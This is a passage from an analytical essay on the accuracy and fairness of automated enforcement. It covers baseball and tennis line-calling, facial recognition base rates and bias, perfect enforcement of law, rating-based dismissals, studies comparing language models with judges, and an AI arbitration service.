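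A rule may be valid but drivers cannot tell what it is. A tribunal cancelled a £160 fine in Putney, south-west London, because the council had put up two contradictory signs, according to Putney.news's *Tribunal cancels £160 Putney Embankment fine over contradictory signs* (2026).

Premise 4 concerns wrongful harm, and a £100 fine under a void order harms the driver as much as a £100 fine based on a faulty reading. Anyone relying on premise 4 therefore has to count both, even though the camera is not at fault when the order is void.

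### Error near the boundary

Even the first question, whether the system measured correctly, can have different answers in different cases. The published median tracking error of baseball's ABS is 0.17 inches, with 99 per cent of errors within 0.48 inches. These errors are small compared with a baseball, which is nearly three inches across, but they matter when the ball passes very close to the edge of the strike zone.

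For a rough calculation, suppose that errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a normal distribution. Both published figures then imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 inches towards or away from any one edge. The chance of a wrong call falls steeply as the ball gets further from the line.

| True distance between the ball and the deciding line | Chance that ABS makes the wrong call |
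|---|---|
| 0.05 inches | 37% |
| 0.1 inches | 25% |
| 0.2 inches | 9% |
| 0.3 inches | 2% |
| 0.5 inches | 0.04% |

An accuracy rate for all pitches includes thousands that pass nowhere near an edge of the strike zone. But players choose which calls to dispute, and a team allowed only two failed challenges has little reason to challenge a call on a pitch that missed the zone by a foot. If challenged pitches were spread evenly within two inches on either side of the edge, ABS would get about 3 per cent of them wrong. If they were all within one inch, it would get about 6 per cent wrong. The error rate would double with the same cameras, so an accuracy figure for ABS means little without the pitches' distances from the edge.

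ABS still applies its own zone much more accurately than umpires do. Judged by that zone, umpires in the players' union's data miscalled at least three in ten pitches just inside its corners.

The definition of the strike zone can matter more than the tracking error. If MLB had set the top of the zone at 54 per cent of a batter's height instead of 53.5, the top for a six-foot batter would be 0.36 inches higher, which is twice the median tracking error. A test of the cameras would not detect this difference, because they would measure the ball's position equally well under either rule.

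Spectators see none of this uncertainty. Tennis adopted the same kind of technology years before baseball. Its Hawk-Eye system estimates the ball's path from several camera images, rather than filming the bounce itself, and then produces an animation in which the ball and the mark it leaves are both sharply drawn. In *You Cannot Be Serious!* (2008), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that viewers naturally take the animation for a picture of what happened. They wanted broadcasters to show the size of the likely error and how confident the system was in each call.

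In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye ruled that a shot by Rafael Nadal had touched the line by one millimetre. Roger Federer thought it was out and asked the umpire to turn the system off. Hawk-Eye's maker gave the system's average error at the time as 3.6 mm. If those errors followed a bell curve, and the ball was as likely beforehand to be just out as just in, a ball shown one millimetre in would have been out about four times in ten. The animation looked as definite as it would have for a ball a foot inside the court.

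A match needs a decision, which is a good reason to let Hawk-Eye's best estimate settle the point but doesn't justify hiding the estimate's uncertainty. Defenders of the system can reply that a blurred mark on the screen would only start an argument, but cricket acknowledges uncertainty and still reaches a decision. When a review predicts that the ball would only have clipped the stumps, the umpire's original decision stands, and spectators have come to accept that.

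Tennis and baseball can also tolerate errors near the line more easily than the police can. A wrong call hurts one player as much as it helps the other, and such calls should roughly even out over a season. A speeding fine has no opponent who gains from it, so the whole loss from a slightly high reading falls on the driver. That is a reason for the margin British police normally allow above the limit, and it explains why a sport can do without one.

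### When the system was switched off

A ball-tracking system's error distribution covers only the balls it tracks, so it leaves out any that land where the system is off. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. On 6 July that year, the system was off for part of Centre Court during one game of the match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova.

Pavlyuchenkova needed one more point to lead 5–4 in the first set when Kartal hit a shot clearly long and the system didn't call it out. The umpire stopped play and, after consulting an official, ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. The All England Club said that an operator had mistakenly deactivated the system on part of the server's side of the court, where it missed three calls. Nobody had told the umpire about the problem,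 but he made two of those calls himself.

The tracking software did not misjudge any of those three balls, so a table of its errors in millimetres would leave them out. For the players, the missed call was the worst error of the tournament. A fair accuracy figure has to include every ball that needed a call and count missing calls as failures. The same applies to a speed camera that is out of service or a face that a police camera never captures, though these gaps mostly let breaches go undetected.

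The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. That dealt with the cause of this failure, but it would not have prevented the false "fault" call in the Fritz match two days later, when the system was on.

### Base rates and live facial recognition

Live facial recognition software gives each comparison between a passing face and the police watchlist a similarity score, and it alerts officers if the score is above a threshold. The important question for a person whom officers stop is how likely an alert is to be right, which depends on three quantities:

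- *s*, the detection rate: the share of watchlisted people passing the camera for whom the system raises an alert
- *f*, the false-alert rate: the share of other passers-by for whom it raises one
- *b*, the base rate: the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist

Share of alerts that are right = s×b / (s×b + f×(1−b))

The top line counts correct alerts as a share of everyone who walks past. The bottom line adds the false ones.

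According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition, the cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force classed 10 as false. The false-alert rate was about 1 in 315,000 faces scanned.

Nobody knows the detection rate on the street, because wanted people whom the system misses walk past unidentified. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, estimated it by putting volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and sending the volunteers past the cameras. Tony Mansfield reported in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) that the system recognised 89 per cent of them at a threshold of 0.6. If the rate was similar in the Met's deployments, the 2,067 correct alerts imply that about 1 face in 1,350 belonged to someone on the watchlist, a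 base rate of 0.00074.

With these values, s×b is 0.00066 and f×(1−b) is 0.0000032, so about 99.5 per cent of alerts are right. Dividing 2,067 by 2,077 gives the same result, but the formula is useful when one of the quantities changes.

If the police used the same cameras to look for so few people that only one passer-by in a million was on the list, only about 22 per cent of alerts would be correct, even though the software was no worse than before. If the base rate stayed at 1 in 1,350 but the false-alert rate rose to 1 in 6,000, which NPL measured at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the share of correct alerts would fall to about 80 per cent. A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it.

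The Met's earlier trials show how the same deployment can produce very different reported error rates. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the trials and reported in 2019 that only 8 of the 42 alerts they could assess, or 19 per cent, were verifiably correct. The Met put its error rate at about one in a thousand because it divided false alerts by all the faces the cameras scanned, while the researchers divided correct alerts by all alerts. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the second describes the risk that officers have stopped the wrong person.

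The technology has improved greatly since then, and critics who still apply the 19 per cent figure to today's systems are out of date. The Met's recent record depends on a low false-alert rate and on watchlists long enough to include roughly one face in every 1,350. A force with different software, a lower threshold or a narrower search would not necessarily match it.

In its figures, the Met also counts an alert as correct if its own officers judge that it was. A correct match can still lead to a wrong stop. Fussey and Murray found out-of-date entries on the watchlists, so officers could correctly identify and stop someone whose case the courts had already dealt with.

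### Error rates by ethnic group

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts that year involved Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If 40 per cent were Black, it would do so about one time in 80, and the probability falls quickly for smaller shares. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, because a false match requires someone similar on the list. Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they are not evidence that the system treats groups equally.

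Larger tests show that differences in accuracy between demographic groups depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019) and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no difference between groups when searching a database.

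In NPL's 2023 test of the Met's facial recognition software, whether false alerts differed significantly between ethnic groups depended on the threshold. At 0.6 and above, the researchers found no statistically significant difference. At 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts rose, and significantly more of them involved Black people than white or Asian people. A police force that lowers the threshold to catch more suspects may therefore also change how evenly false alerts are spread across ethnic groups.

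British police have faced that choice with retrospective facial recognition, which compares a picture of an unknown suspect with millions of custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL's tests of the algorithm then in use on the Police National Database. NPL searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

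Police chiefs already knew about the bias and had raised the threshold to reduce it, which cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. *The Guardian* reported that month that the chiefs reversed the decision after forces complained they were losing leads. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests. Until then, forces had been getting more investigative leads but also more false matches, and Black women were subject to far more than their share of those.

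### Wrongful arrests

Retrospective searches have led to the best-documented wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop camera, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff on suspicion of carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. In all of these cases police officers relied on the match, but the search itself also carries a particular danger.

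That danger depends on the base rate, which here is the chance that the culprit's photograph is in the database. If it is not, every candidate the software returns is innocent, and the best candidate may look very much like the culprit because the software has picked the closest face out of millions. A witness who then sees that photograph in a line-up may easily make the same mistake, so the witness's identification adds less evidence than it appears to.

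The eight arrests are a minimum, and no error rate can be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many searches American police forces run or how many innocent people pleaded guilty without learning that software had picked them out.

With live systems, police normally stop a person before making any arrest, which limits the harm from a mistake but does not remove it. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime community worker, after a false alert. They held him for more than twenty minutes and asked for his fingerprints, even though he showed them identification.

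### Comparison with people

Premise 3 requires a comparison with the people whom the system replaces. People are poor at face matching. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and officers with longer service were no more accurate.

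The officers did badly, but this result does not directly measure what live facial recognition replaces. A passport officer compares one face with one photograph, but no officer can compare 3 million passing faces with thousands of photographs, so most of those checks would not happen without the software. The software mainly adds enforcement, along with a small number of wrongful stops that would not otherwise happen. A fair comparison is with whatever else the police would do to find the same people, such as knocking on doors or stopping people who fit a description, but forces seldom publish how often those methods pick out the wrong person.

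Line calling allows a more direct comparison, and it shows that people's errors also tend to go in one direction. In *Perceptual Mislocalization of Bouncing Balls by Professional Tennis Referees* (2008), David Whitney and colleagues reviewed video of more than 4,000 points and found 83 wrong calls, 70 of which were balls called out that were in. They attributed this bias to human vision, which shifts the apparent position of a moving object in its direction of travel. A machine that removes this bias improves on people in a way that average error in millimetres does not measure.

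The strongest evidence for premise 3 in criminal justice comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following its ranking of defendants by risk could reduce missed appearances by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 42 per cent without more missed appearances.

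Ground truth was much harder to obtain here than in tennis, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, whose released defendants included people the strict judges would have jailed. The estimate covers only what the algorithm predicts. Many American courts ask whether a defendant is dangerous, and Wang and colleagues cite legal scholars who consider "dangerousness" ill-defined in law. To score predictions of dangerousness, a developer usually has to substitute something the records contain, often a new arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

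### Weighing the two kinds of error

Suppose an authority has a system that beats people on a fair test. It still has to decide how to trade wrongful findings against missed breaches, which premise 4 ignores. Let *w* be the harm of acting against an innocent person and *m* the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than doing nothing when the probability that the finding is right exceeds

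w / (w + m)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this is taken to mean that punishing an innocent person is ten times as harmful as letting a guilty person go, an authority should punish only when it is at least 91 per cent sure of guilt. If the two harms are equal, it needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure.

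These weights depend on what an alert leads to, so one threshold cannot suit every use of the same alert. A two-minute conversation in the street harms an innocent person much less than a night in a cell. In the example of the rare suspect, where 22 per cent of alerts were right, stopping people would be justified only if missing the suspect was more than three and a half times as bad as stopping a stranger. Many people would accept that weighting for a murderer but not for a shoplifter, and hardly anyone would accept an arrest on the same evidence.

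Whoever sets the threshold in effect chooses *w* and *m*. The software cannot supply them, and the manufacturer has no special authority to choose them. When police chiefs restored the lower threshold for database searches, they accepted more false matches in return for more leads.

The calculation also counts all wrongful findings equally. A hundred mistakes spread randomly across a city produce the same total as a hundred concentrated in one neighbourhood or ethnic group. People who are repeatedly stopped because they resemble somebody on a list will reasonably object to such a concentration even if the total is low, and an authority that reports only the total cannot answer their objection.

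## Rules, standards and discretion

According to Premise 5, an authority loses nothing of comparable importance when it replaces people with a more accurate system. The most obvious loss is discretion. A police officer can let a speeding driver off, and a manager with grounds to dismiss someone can give a warning instead. An automated system allows for leniency only if somebody has written it into the specification, as British police forces did when they set their enforcement threshold above the speed limit.

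Legal writers call a system that catches every breach "perfect enforcement". In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, Mulligan (2008) listed early steps towards it, including red-light cameras, bars that record customers' driving licences, and the personal details that iTunes embedded in every song it sold. The last two involve private businesses, so the debate concerns companies as well as the police. Guenther points out in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that the ambition is much older than the technology.

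### Four claims against exact enforcement

Critics of perfect enforcement make four claims:

- Lawmakers write many rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time.
- Every rule catches some cases that its purpose does not cover.
- Some people who break a rule are right to do so.
- Lawmakers set penalties to suit a low chance of detection.

If these claims are true, a system can apply the written rule without error and still impose punishments that nobody intended or could justify.

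Partial enforcement used to be unavoidable. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that most existing laws date from a time when catching anyone took officers, money and time, so their drafters probably assumed a good deal of leniency. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, argues that lawmakers sometimes deliberately write a rule that differs from the behavior they want. For example, a council that wants traffic to move at 35 mph might post a limit of 30, because most drivers go about 5 mph over the posted limit and voters would not accept the heavy fines needed to hold them to exactly 35. A camera that fined everyone above 30 would then make traffic slower than the council wanted. *Laws That Are Made To Be Broken* makes a bolder argument, defending laws that a legislature passes with the intention that a certain share of people will break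 them.

Defenders of exact enforcement can answer that the council should amend the rule. Once cameras can hold drivers to 35, the council can post 35 as the limit, and the sign will no longer mislead careful drivers who believed the old one. This answer is convincing if the council changes the sign before it turns on the cameras. Law & Liberty's *More on the Moderate Violation of Speeding Laws* argues that a government that has long tolerated driving 10 mph over the limit acts improperly if it ends that tolerance without announcing it.

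Penalties need the same adjustment. The economist Gary Becker set out in 1968 how the size of a fine and the chance of detection can substitute for each other. In the simplest version, a driver who weighs up the costs responds to

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

If the police detect one speeding journey in 200, a £100 fine costs the driver an average of 50p per offence. If a camera detects every one, the average rises to £100. A legislature that was content with the old level of deterrence should therefore cut the fine to 50p.

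Cutting the fine would not be enough in England, because drivers who get twelve points within three years are usually banned. Each offence carries three points, and the police have 14 days to send the first notice. A commuter who passed a new camera at 36 mph every working day could therefore commit ten offences, worth 30 points, before hearing from them. An officer at the roadside would have stopped the commuter on the first day.

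Fresno, California, came close to perfect detection when it used smart water meters to enforce its limits on watering gardens. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the experiment (2023), governments often decline to use such technology even though it makes monitoring almost free. The full paper, *Man vs. Machine*, by Browne, Gazze, Greenstone and Rostapshova, helps to explain why. The researchers randomly assigned households to automated enforcement or human inspectors. Automation raised the share of households penalised from 0.1 to 14 per cent and cut summer water use by 3 per cent. It also raised complaints by 1,102 per cent, and the city cancelled it. People may have complained because they disliked getting caught, so the complaints do not prove that the fines were unjust. But larger fines made little difference to behaviour, so the city could probably have charged much less and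 saved nearly as much water.

### The letter and the spirit

Amendment works less well when a rule covers cases outside its purpose. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why every rule does this. A restaurant may ban dogs because they often disturb customers. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a quiet dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive, because it lets in other noisy animals. The owner can add an exception for guide dogs, but the new rule will still give the wrong result in other cases. Schauer thought rules were valuable partly because they take decisions away from people who might judge badly, so he did not conclude that officials should drop a rule whenever it gives a wrong result.

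The public seems to want enforcement to follow a law's purpose, at least for small breaches. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 people online to imagine driving on a road with a 55 mph limit. Of those who imagined driving at 57 mph, three-quarters said it was illegal but none thought they should get a ticket. At 87 mph, 88 per cent thought they should get one. Because people may be lenient with themselves, a further study asked some participants about a stranger. Their views on punishment again depended on whether they thought the stranger had violated the law's purpose.

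The paper's study of disabled parking is harder to interpret. One group imagined they were disabled and had parked in a disabled bay, but in a friend's car without the required number plate, which broke the rule without defeating its purpose. The other group imagined they had the plate but were not disabled. In the first group 57 per cent thought they should get a ticket, compared with 33 per cent in the second. Garcia and colleagues stress the 33 per cent because it shows that people blame conduct that violates only the spirit of a law. But more people wanted to punish a breach of the letter alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The 33 per cent would also have fined someone who broke no rule, and one of the main reasons for writing rules down is to prevent that.

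### Speeding to the hospital

The standard example of a justified breach is a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many crimes allow a defence of necessity for someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. If a court would accept that defence, the driver is not guilty and the fine is wrong. This is a problem of accuracy, because the camera measured the car's speed but did not check for a defence.

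A volunteer who carries blood by motorcycle may have no such defence on a routine delivery, and then depends on leniency. Parliament could sensibly extend the exemption for emergency vehicles to these volunteers, because blood deliveries are regular and easy to define, but it could not list every emergency in advance.

A speed camera lets a driver rush to the hospital and contest the fine afterwards, but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes that option. In *Should we make crime impossible?*, Rich calls government requirements of this type "impossibility structures" and examines a device that stops a drunk driver from using a car. The drawbacks Rich lists include lost privacy and autonomy, the prevention of occasional crimes that do good, and less discussion of whether the underlying rule is right. Rich would accept such devices for strict-liability offences, but not for most other crimes.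 Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes his reason, that perfect prevention threatens "our right to be free in our thoughts".

People have long worried about how automated enforcement affects discussion of the rule. Stanford CIS (2010), a blog post from the university's Center for Internet and Society, cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that people cannot practise civil disobedience against a rule they cannot break. Under such a rule, Rosa Parks could not have protested by refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus. Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, endorses a similar argument that voters could hardly have decided to legalise marijuana if nobody had ever used it.

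The Stanford post then asks whether anyone who could make murder impossible would decline to do so. Hardly anyone would, so disobedience is not always valuable. Its value depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong and how much harm people do by breaking it.

President Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed. This is plausible for speeding, because a camera network that fined every speeder would anger most voters, but much less so for a law that burdens a small minority, such as the former bans on gay sex, because the majority could enforce it strictly without being affected themselves.

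### Bias in discretion

The best objection to discretion is that people use it unequally. Florida highway patrol officers often do drivers a favour by recording a speed just below the point at which the fine increases. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that minority drivers received this discount less often than white drivers, and estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. Such bias is hard to challenge in any one case, because the driver who gets the full fine really was speeding. Garcia and colleagues warn that officers may hold people who look foreign to the letter of the law and others only to its spirit.

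The philosopher Barry Lam defends discretion in *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025). He would rather have institutions rely on people with good judgement than keep adding rules to restrain people without it. That is a reasonable aim for a small profession with careful recruitment, but a police force has to plan for the officers it has. Automated enforcement still involves discretion, because somebody chooses the thresholds and the camera sites. Those choices are easier to check for bias because there are fewer of them and they are recorded, whereas an officer who lets a driver go often leaves no record.

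Hartzog and colleagues propose a compromise: an authority that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should preserve human effort or add friction in the others. For example, people should review the offences that cameras detect. The law could also limit what a system may do even when the technology would allow more, much as it requires police to get authorisation before they tap a phone.

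Deliberate inefficiency alone is a poor substitute for judgement. A police force that switched its cameras off on half of all days would spare half the reckless drivers along with half the parents rushing to hospital. A human reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the drivers' reasons, so a space for explanations on the notice might do more good than switching cameras off. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty, which other reasons can outweigh, not to enforce its own law to the maximum. This argument has a similar difficulty, because the duty rules out fining everyone but does not establish whom an official should spare.

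For routine speeding, premise 5 is fairly secure if the authority first corrects the limit and the penalty. Ending biased leniency is also a real gain there. The premise is much weaker where the penalty is severe and circumstances vary widely, as when someone loses a job.

### Just cause and the rating threshold

Just cause is the standard for dismissal in many union contracts, and in 1966 the American arbitrator Carroll Daugherty broke it down into seven questions, which are still influential:

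- Did the employer warn the employee of the consequences?
- Was the employer's rule reasonable?
- Did the employer investigate before deciding?
- Was the investigation fair?
- Did it produce substantial proof?
- Had the employer treated other employees in the same way?
- Did the penalty fit the offence and the employee's record?

An arbitrator who finds misconduct but considers dismissal too harsh can often give the worker the job back and substitute a suspension.

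An app company can replace all seven questions with one number. In a hypothetical example, it closes the account of any driver whose average over the last 100 ratings falls below 4.6 stars out of five. A driver with an average of 4.62 gets one star from a passenger who is furious about a traffic jam. If that rating replaces an old five-star one, the average drops to 4.58 and the company closes the driver's account. Another driver, with an average of 4.90, gets one star after threatening a passenger. The same replacement lowers that average to 4.86, so the driver can keep working.

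The company has calculated both averages correctly. But it has not found out what happened in either car, and it has no way to impose a lighter penalty or take account of ten good years. The burden of proof has also moved from the employer, who must defend a dismissal under just cause, to the driver, who must somehow show that the number is unfair.

The company could restore part of the standard by improving the rule. It could send a warning at 4.7, suspend drivers before closing their accounts, and discard ratings from journeys with long delays. Investigation is harder to automate than a warning because somebody has to hear both sides.

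The threshold prevents managers from favoring friends, but drivers who behave the same way may still be treated differently if passengers rate them differently. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2017), Alex Rosenblat and colleagues argued that passengers' prejudices can affect the ratings they give. A company that could not lawfully dismiss drivers because of their race might then do so indirectly by acting on those ratings.

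A language model could apply all seven of Daugherty's questions to a file of evidence, so automation no longer requires replacing the standard with a number. The closest evidence on how well a model might answer them comes from experiments that compare models with judges.

### Language models compared with judges

Lawyers call a judge formalist if the judge follows the legal materials wherever they lead, and realist if fairness, policy or sympathy also affects the result. Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) tested which description fits GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They gave it an appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military chief had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether convicting him required proof that he had directed his support specifically towards those crimes.

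The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The file contained a precedent for either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either deeply regretted the war's violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the court and showed no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four resulting versions 25 times.

GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students did so about nine times in ten, and the judges only about four times in ten. Across all four versions, precedent had a significant effect on the model and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Even when Posner and Saran told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions.

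Each version had only about eight judges, and they were free to depart from the precedent because it was not binding, only persuasive. GPT-4o could not take in the full trial judgment and worked from its own summaries. A defendant's remorse might also bear on his intent, in which case the judges were right to consider it.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with the newer GPT-5 and a more ordinary case that allows a direct comparison between a rule and a standard. A passenger injured in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law does not. In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule requires it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, where a standard requires it to apply the law of the state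 with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original experiment, took that to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave that answer 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for either party did not sway them, but they seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, whereas the designers' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, as one would expect if a standard gives judges more room to do what they think is just.

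GPT-5's score of 100 per cent against the judges' 52 supports premise 3 less strongly than it appears to, because the correct answer is in doubt for half of the test. Posner and Saran are not convinced that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas because the car was rented there and the accident and medical treatment happened there. If the standard allows a court to give those facts more weight than a shared home state, that judge made no error, and GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows only that it gave the answer the test's designers expected. The judges have less excuse for their errors under the rule, although they had only 50 minutes and none of their usual help from clerks.

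Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but other models were less consistent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 75 per cent and tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always followed the standard and never the rule. It apparently defaulted to the law of the shared home state regardless of the instructions. The most capable models in the test were therefore the most formalist, but formalism varies between language models.

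Models disagreed even more on a different legal question. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked models whether to break a contract when doing so and paying compensation would be economically efficient. One model advised breaking it 3.9 per cent of the time and another 100 per cent. They conclude that a court or company that chooses a model is also choosing a philosophy of contract law. Such results also make it harder to believe that models can supply neutral evidence of what legal words mean. Pruss and Allen reject that idea in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

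Criminal sentencing usually leaves a judge much more freedom. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's was. The study treats this closeness as a sign that properly prompted models can be more accurate.

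The greater consistency is an advantage, because two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences. The claim about accuracy does not follow, because closeness to the average sentence shows accuracy only if the average is roughly right. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, an average of 8, and a model always gives 9. The model is one year from the average, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of only 3.4.

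Posner regards the models' formalism as a possible weakness. In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students apply the law in the same rigid way, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. Some defendants might well want a rigid judge, such as an unsympathetic defendant with a strong precedent. Posner's stronger objection is that models learn from published opinions, in which judges give the official reasons for their decisions and leave out whatever else influenced them. A model trained on these opinions may reproduce the reasons without the judgement behind them.

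This suggests that in just-cause cases a model might judge well whether the employer gave a warning, but less well whether dismissal was too harsh after twenty years' service. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved a dismissal.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The AAA says it trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

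1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and correct the system's summaries of them.
2. The system summarises the whole case, with the main issues and a timeline, and the parties comment.
3. The system analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
4. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

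The parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The AAA emphasises that a human always decides, but the value of the arbitrator's signature depends on how closely they check the draft.

The AAA says on its website that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported an AAA estimate that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. Neither set of figures measures whether the awards are right. The AAA could test that by giving the same files to several independent arbitrators who had not seen the draft and comparing their awards with the system's. It could also publish how often its own arbitrators change the result.

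Gorer (2026) notes in *AI Arbitration* that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the training data may be selective and the model may repeat old biases in the industry. Gorer also fears a two-tier system in which humans decide large claims and AI decides small ones. A builder with a small claim may reasonably reply that ordinary arbitration costs too much to be a real alternative.

American courts offer little protection against a badly reasoned award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, they can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot review the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that an AI-invented citation would probably not be enough by itself to set an award aside. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case.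 A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether an arbitrator may do that.

Legislators have begun to limit the use of AI in deciding disputes. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems used in the administration of justice as high-risk, and HSF Kramer expects this to cover automated decisions in arbitration. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

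No comparable service appears to decide employment cases yet. The AAA expects to extend its tool to them eventually, but the current version could handle few disputed dismissals. It takes no witness testimony, and such cases often depend on whether the arbitrator believes the worker or the supervisor. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, expects even stronger resistance in labour arbitration, where a worker's livelihood is at stake.

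## Appeals, and what overturn rates show

To appeal is to ask someone who can change a decision to review it. Drivers fined by post, workers locked out of an app and batters who disagree with the umpire can all appeal in principle. Whether they do, and whether appealing helps them when they are right, depends on details that claims about accuracy don't cover.

Challenges should be accessible, reviewers impartial and redress effective, according to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. For a particular appeal, that comes down to seven practical requirements:

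- notice of the decision and the reasons for it
- enough time to prepare a case, and a prompt answer
- a cost that is small compared with what is at stake
- access to the evidence, and a chance to add to it
- a decider who is independent of whoever made the first decision
- suspension of the penalty until the appeal is over
- a remedy that restores what the person lost

An appeal can meet six of these and still be useless. A worker who wins after three months but gets no back pay has lost three months' income. Abiri also wants remedies to correct both a bad outcome and the rule that produced it.

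Baseball's ABS does well on most of the list. The batter, pitcher or catcher challenges a call by tapping his helmet straight after it, the camera review takes 15 to 20 seconds, and any correction applies before the next pitch. Its weak point is evidence, because the player has only his own view of the ball. Each challenge also carries a risk, because a team is allowed only two failed ones.

Baseball is also unusual in publishing the location of nearly every pitch, so outsiders can count the wrong calls that nobody appealed. Hardly any court or agency can count its unappealed mistakes this way.

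### The first season of baseball challenges

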